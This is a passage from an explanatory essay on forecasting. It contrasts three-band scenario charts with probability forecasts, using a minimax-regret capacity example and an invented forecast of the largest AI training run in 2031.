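| 6 GW | 0 | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 GW | 4 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| **15 GW** | **9** | **5** | **9** | **9** |
| 18 GW | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

Building 15 GW minimizes the largest regret. The company needs no probabilities to work this out, but the answer depends entirely on the outer bands, not on the central case. If the forecaster raised the aggressive band from 18 to 26 GW, the same rule would give 21 GW, even if everyone thought 26 GW was very unlikely. The rule therefore suits a planner who trusts the limits of the range more than any probabilities within it, but it works very badly when the outer bands are arbitrary.

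The company could also build 10 GW and reserve land and equipment for another 8 GW, to use only if customers sign enough contracts by a set date. It would pay for the reservation but avoid much of the regret in both the conservative and aggressive cases. To set this up, it needs to know what evidence it will have before that date, and few three-band charts include this information.

### A three-band compute forecast, rewritten

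Suppose a research group forecasts the largest AI training run of 2031. In this invented example, the largest run of 2026 takes 10²⁷ FLOP. The group multiplies three inputs and sets them all low or all high for the outer bands:

| Change from 2026 to 2031 | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster | 5-fold | 20-fold | 80-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 2.5-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
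| Length of the run | half | unchanged | double |
| **Largest run of 2031 (FLOP)** | **6 × 10²⁷** | **10²⁹** | **1.6 × 10³⁰** |

The group thinks each input has a 10% chance of falling below its low value and a 10% chance of exceeding its high value. It can turn the chart into a probability forecast in four steps:

1. **Median.** The central inputs multiply to 100, so the median is 10²⁹ FLOP if the trend continues.
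2. **Interval and correlation.** Spending could be two doublings above or below its central value, and the other two inputs one doubling each. The group judges that every pair has a correlation of 0.3, because strong AI revenue would raise spending and encourage longer runs, but a chip shortage would raise prices. The combined range is √(2² + 1² + 1² + 2 × 0.3 × (2 + 2 + 1)), or three doublings. The 80% interval is therefore a factor of 8 on either side of the median, from 1.3 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
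3. **Trend break.** The group gives a 25% chance that the trend breaks before 2031, which is what 14 years without a break would suggest to someone with no other information. If it breaks, the group expects a median of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as the old conservative band, with an 80% interval of a factor of 16 on either side.
4. **Combined forecast.** Weighting the two cases by 75% and 25% gives an overall median of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and an 80% interval from 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁹.

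The width of the interval in step 2 depends heavily on the correlation between the inputs. The interval would be a factor of 5.5 on either side if they were independent, and a factor of 16 if they were perfectly correlated, as in the stacked bands.

The outcome has about a 16% chance of falling below the conservative band and only a 3% chance of exceeding the aggressive one, although the original chart looks symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. As a 10th percentile, the conservative band is too low if the trend continues and too high once the group allows for a break.

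The group also has to name a fact that would change its forecast. One option is whether, by the end of 2028, anyone has published an estimate above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run. On the central path, the largest run would already have passed 6 × 10²⁷. If the trend continues to 2031, the group gives a 5% chance that no such estimate will have been published by the end of 2028. If the trend breaks, it gives a 50% chance. If no such estimate has been published by then, the probability of a break would rise from 25% to 77%, and the overall median would fall to about 10²⁸ FLOP. If one has, the probability would fall to 15% and the median would rise to about 8 × 10²⁸.

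These figures assume that developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate compute. If there were also a one-in-three chance that developers kept every large run secret, the absence of an estimate would raise the probability of a break only to about 38%. A better fact might be one that becomes public anyway, such as how much power the largest AI data centre uses, though it is weaker evidence about any single training run.

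The group could publish the result in a few lines:

> We expect the largest training run of 2031 to take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁹. This forecast includes a 25% chance that the current trend breaks. If the trend holds, our median is 10²⁹ and our interval is 1.3 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁹, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. If nobody has published an estimate above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2028, we will lower our median to about 10²⁸.

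### The case for keeping three bands

The rewritten forecast depends on judgements about the correlation, the chance of a break and the size of the drop afterwards. The original didn't need these judgements, and nobody has measured any of the three quantities. If the group gave a break a 10% chance instead of 25%, the bottom of its overall interval would rise from 3 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Readers could easily think the interval is more exact than it is.

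Three bands take little work to make. Goldstein points out that agencies can produce scenarios with existing software and relatively little training, while full probability forecasts had required researchers who understood time-series statistics and could write their own programs. A small research group can update a three-band chart in a spreadsheet whenever new data arrive.

They are also easy to audit. A critic of the invented forecast can check the central case by hand by multiplying 20 by 5. If the critic thinks spending will grow 10-fold instead of 20-fold, the central case falls to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Checking the combined interval takes a computer, and changing one input means repeating the whole calculation.

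Readers can understand a band as an if–then statement, that compute will reach a certain level if spending grows at a certain rate. Few will know what a correlation of 0.3 means. Bernanke wanted more scenarios but warned that publishing too many could confuse the public.

Forecasters can keep most of these advantages and still state probabilities. The group could draw its outer curves to end at 1.3 × 10²⁸ and 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, label them as the 10th and 90th percentiles conditional on the trend continuing, and note underneath that the trend has a 25% chance of breaking. The group would need to add one line to its spreadsheet for the correlation, and critics could still check the inputs by hand.
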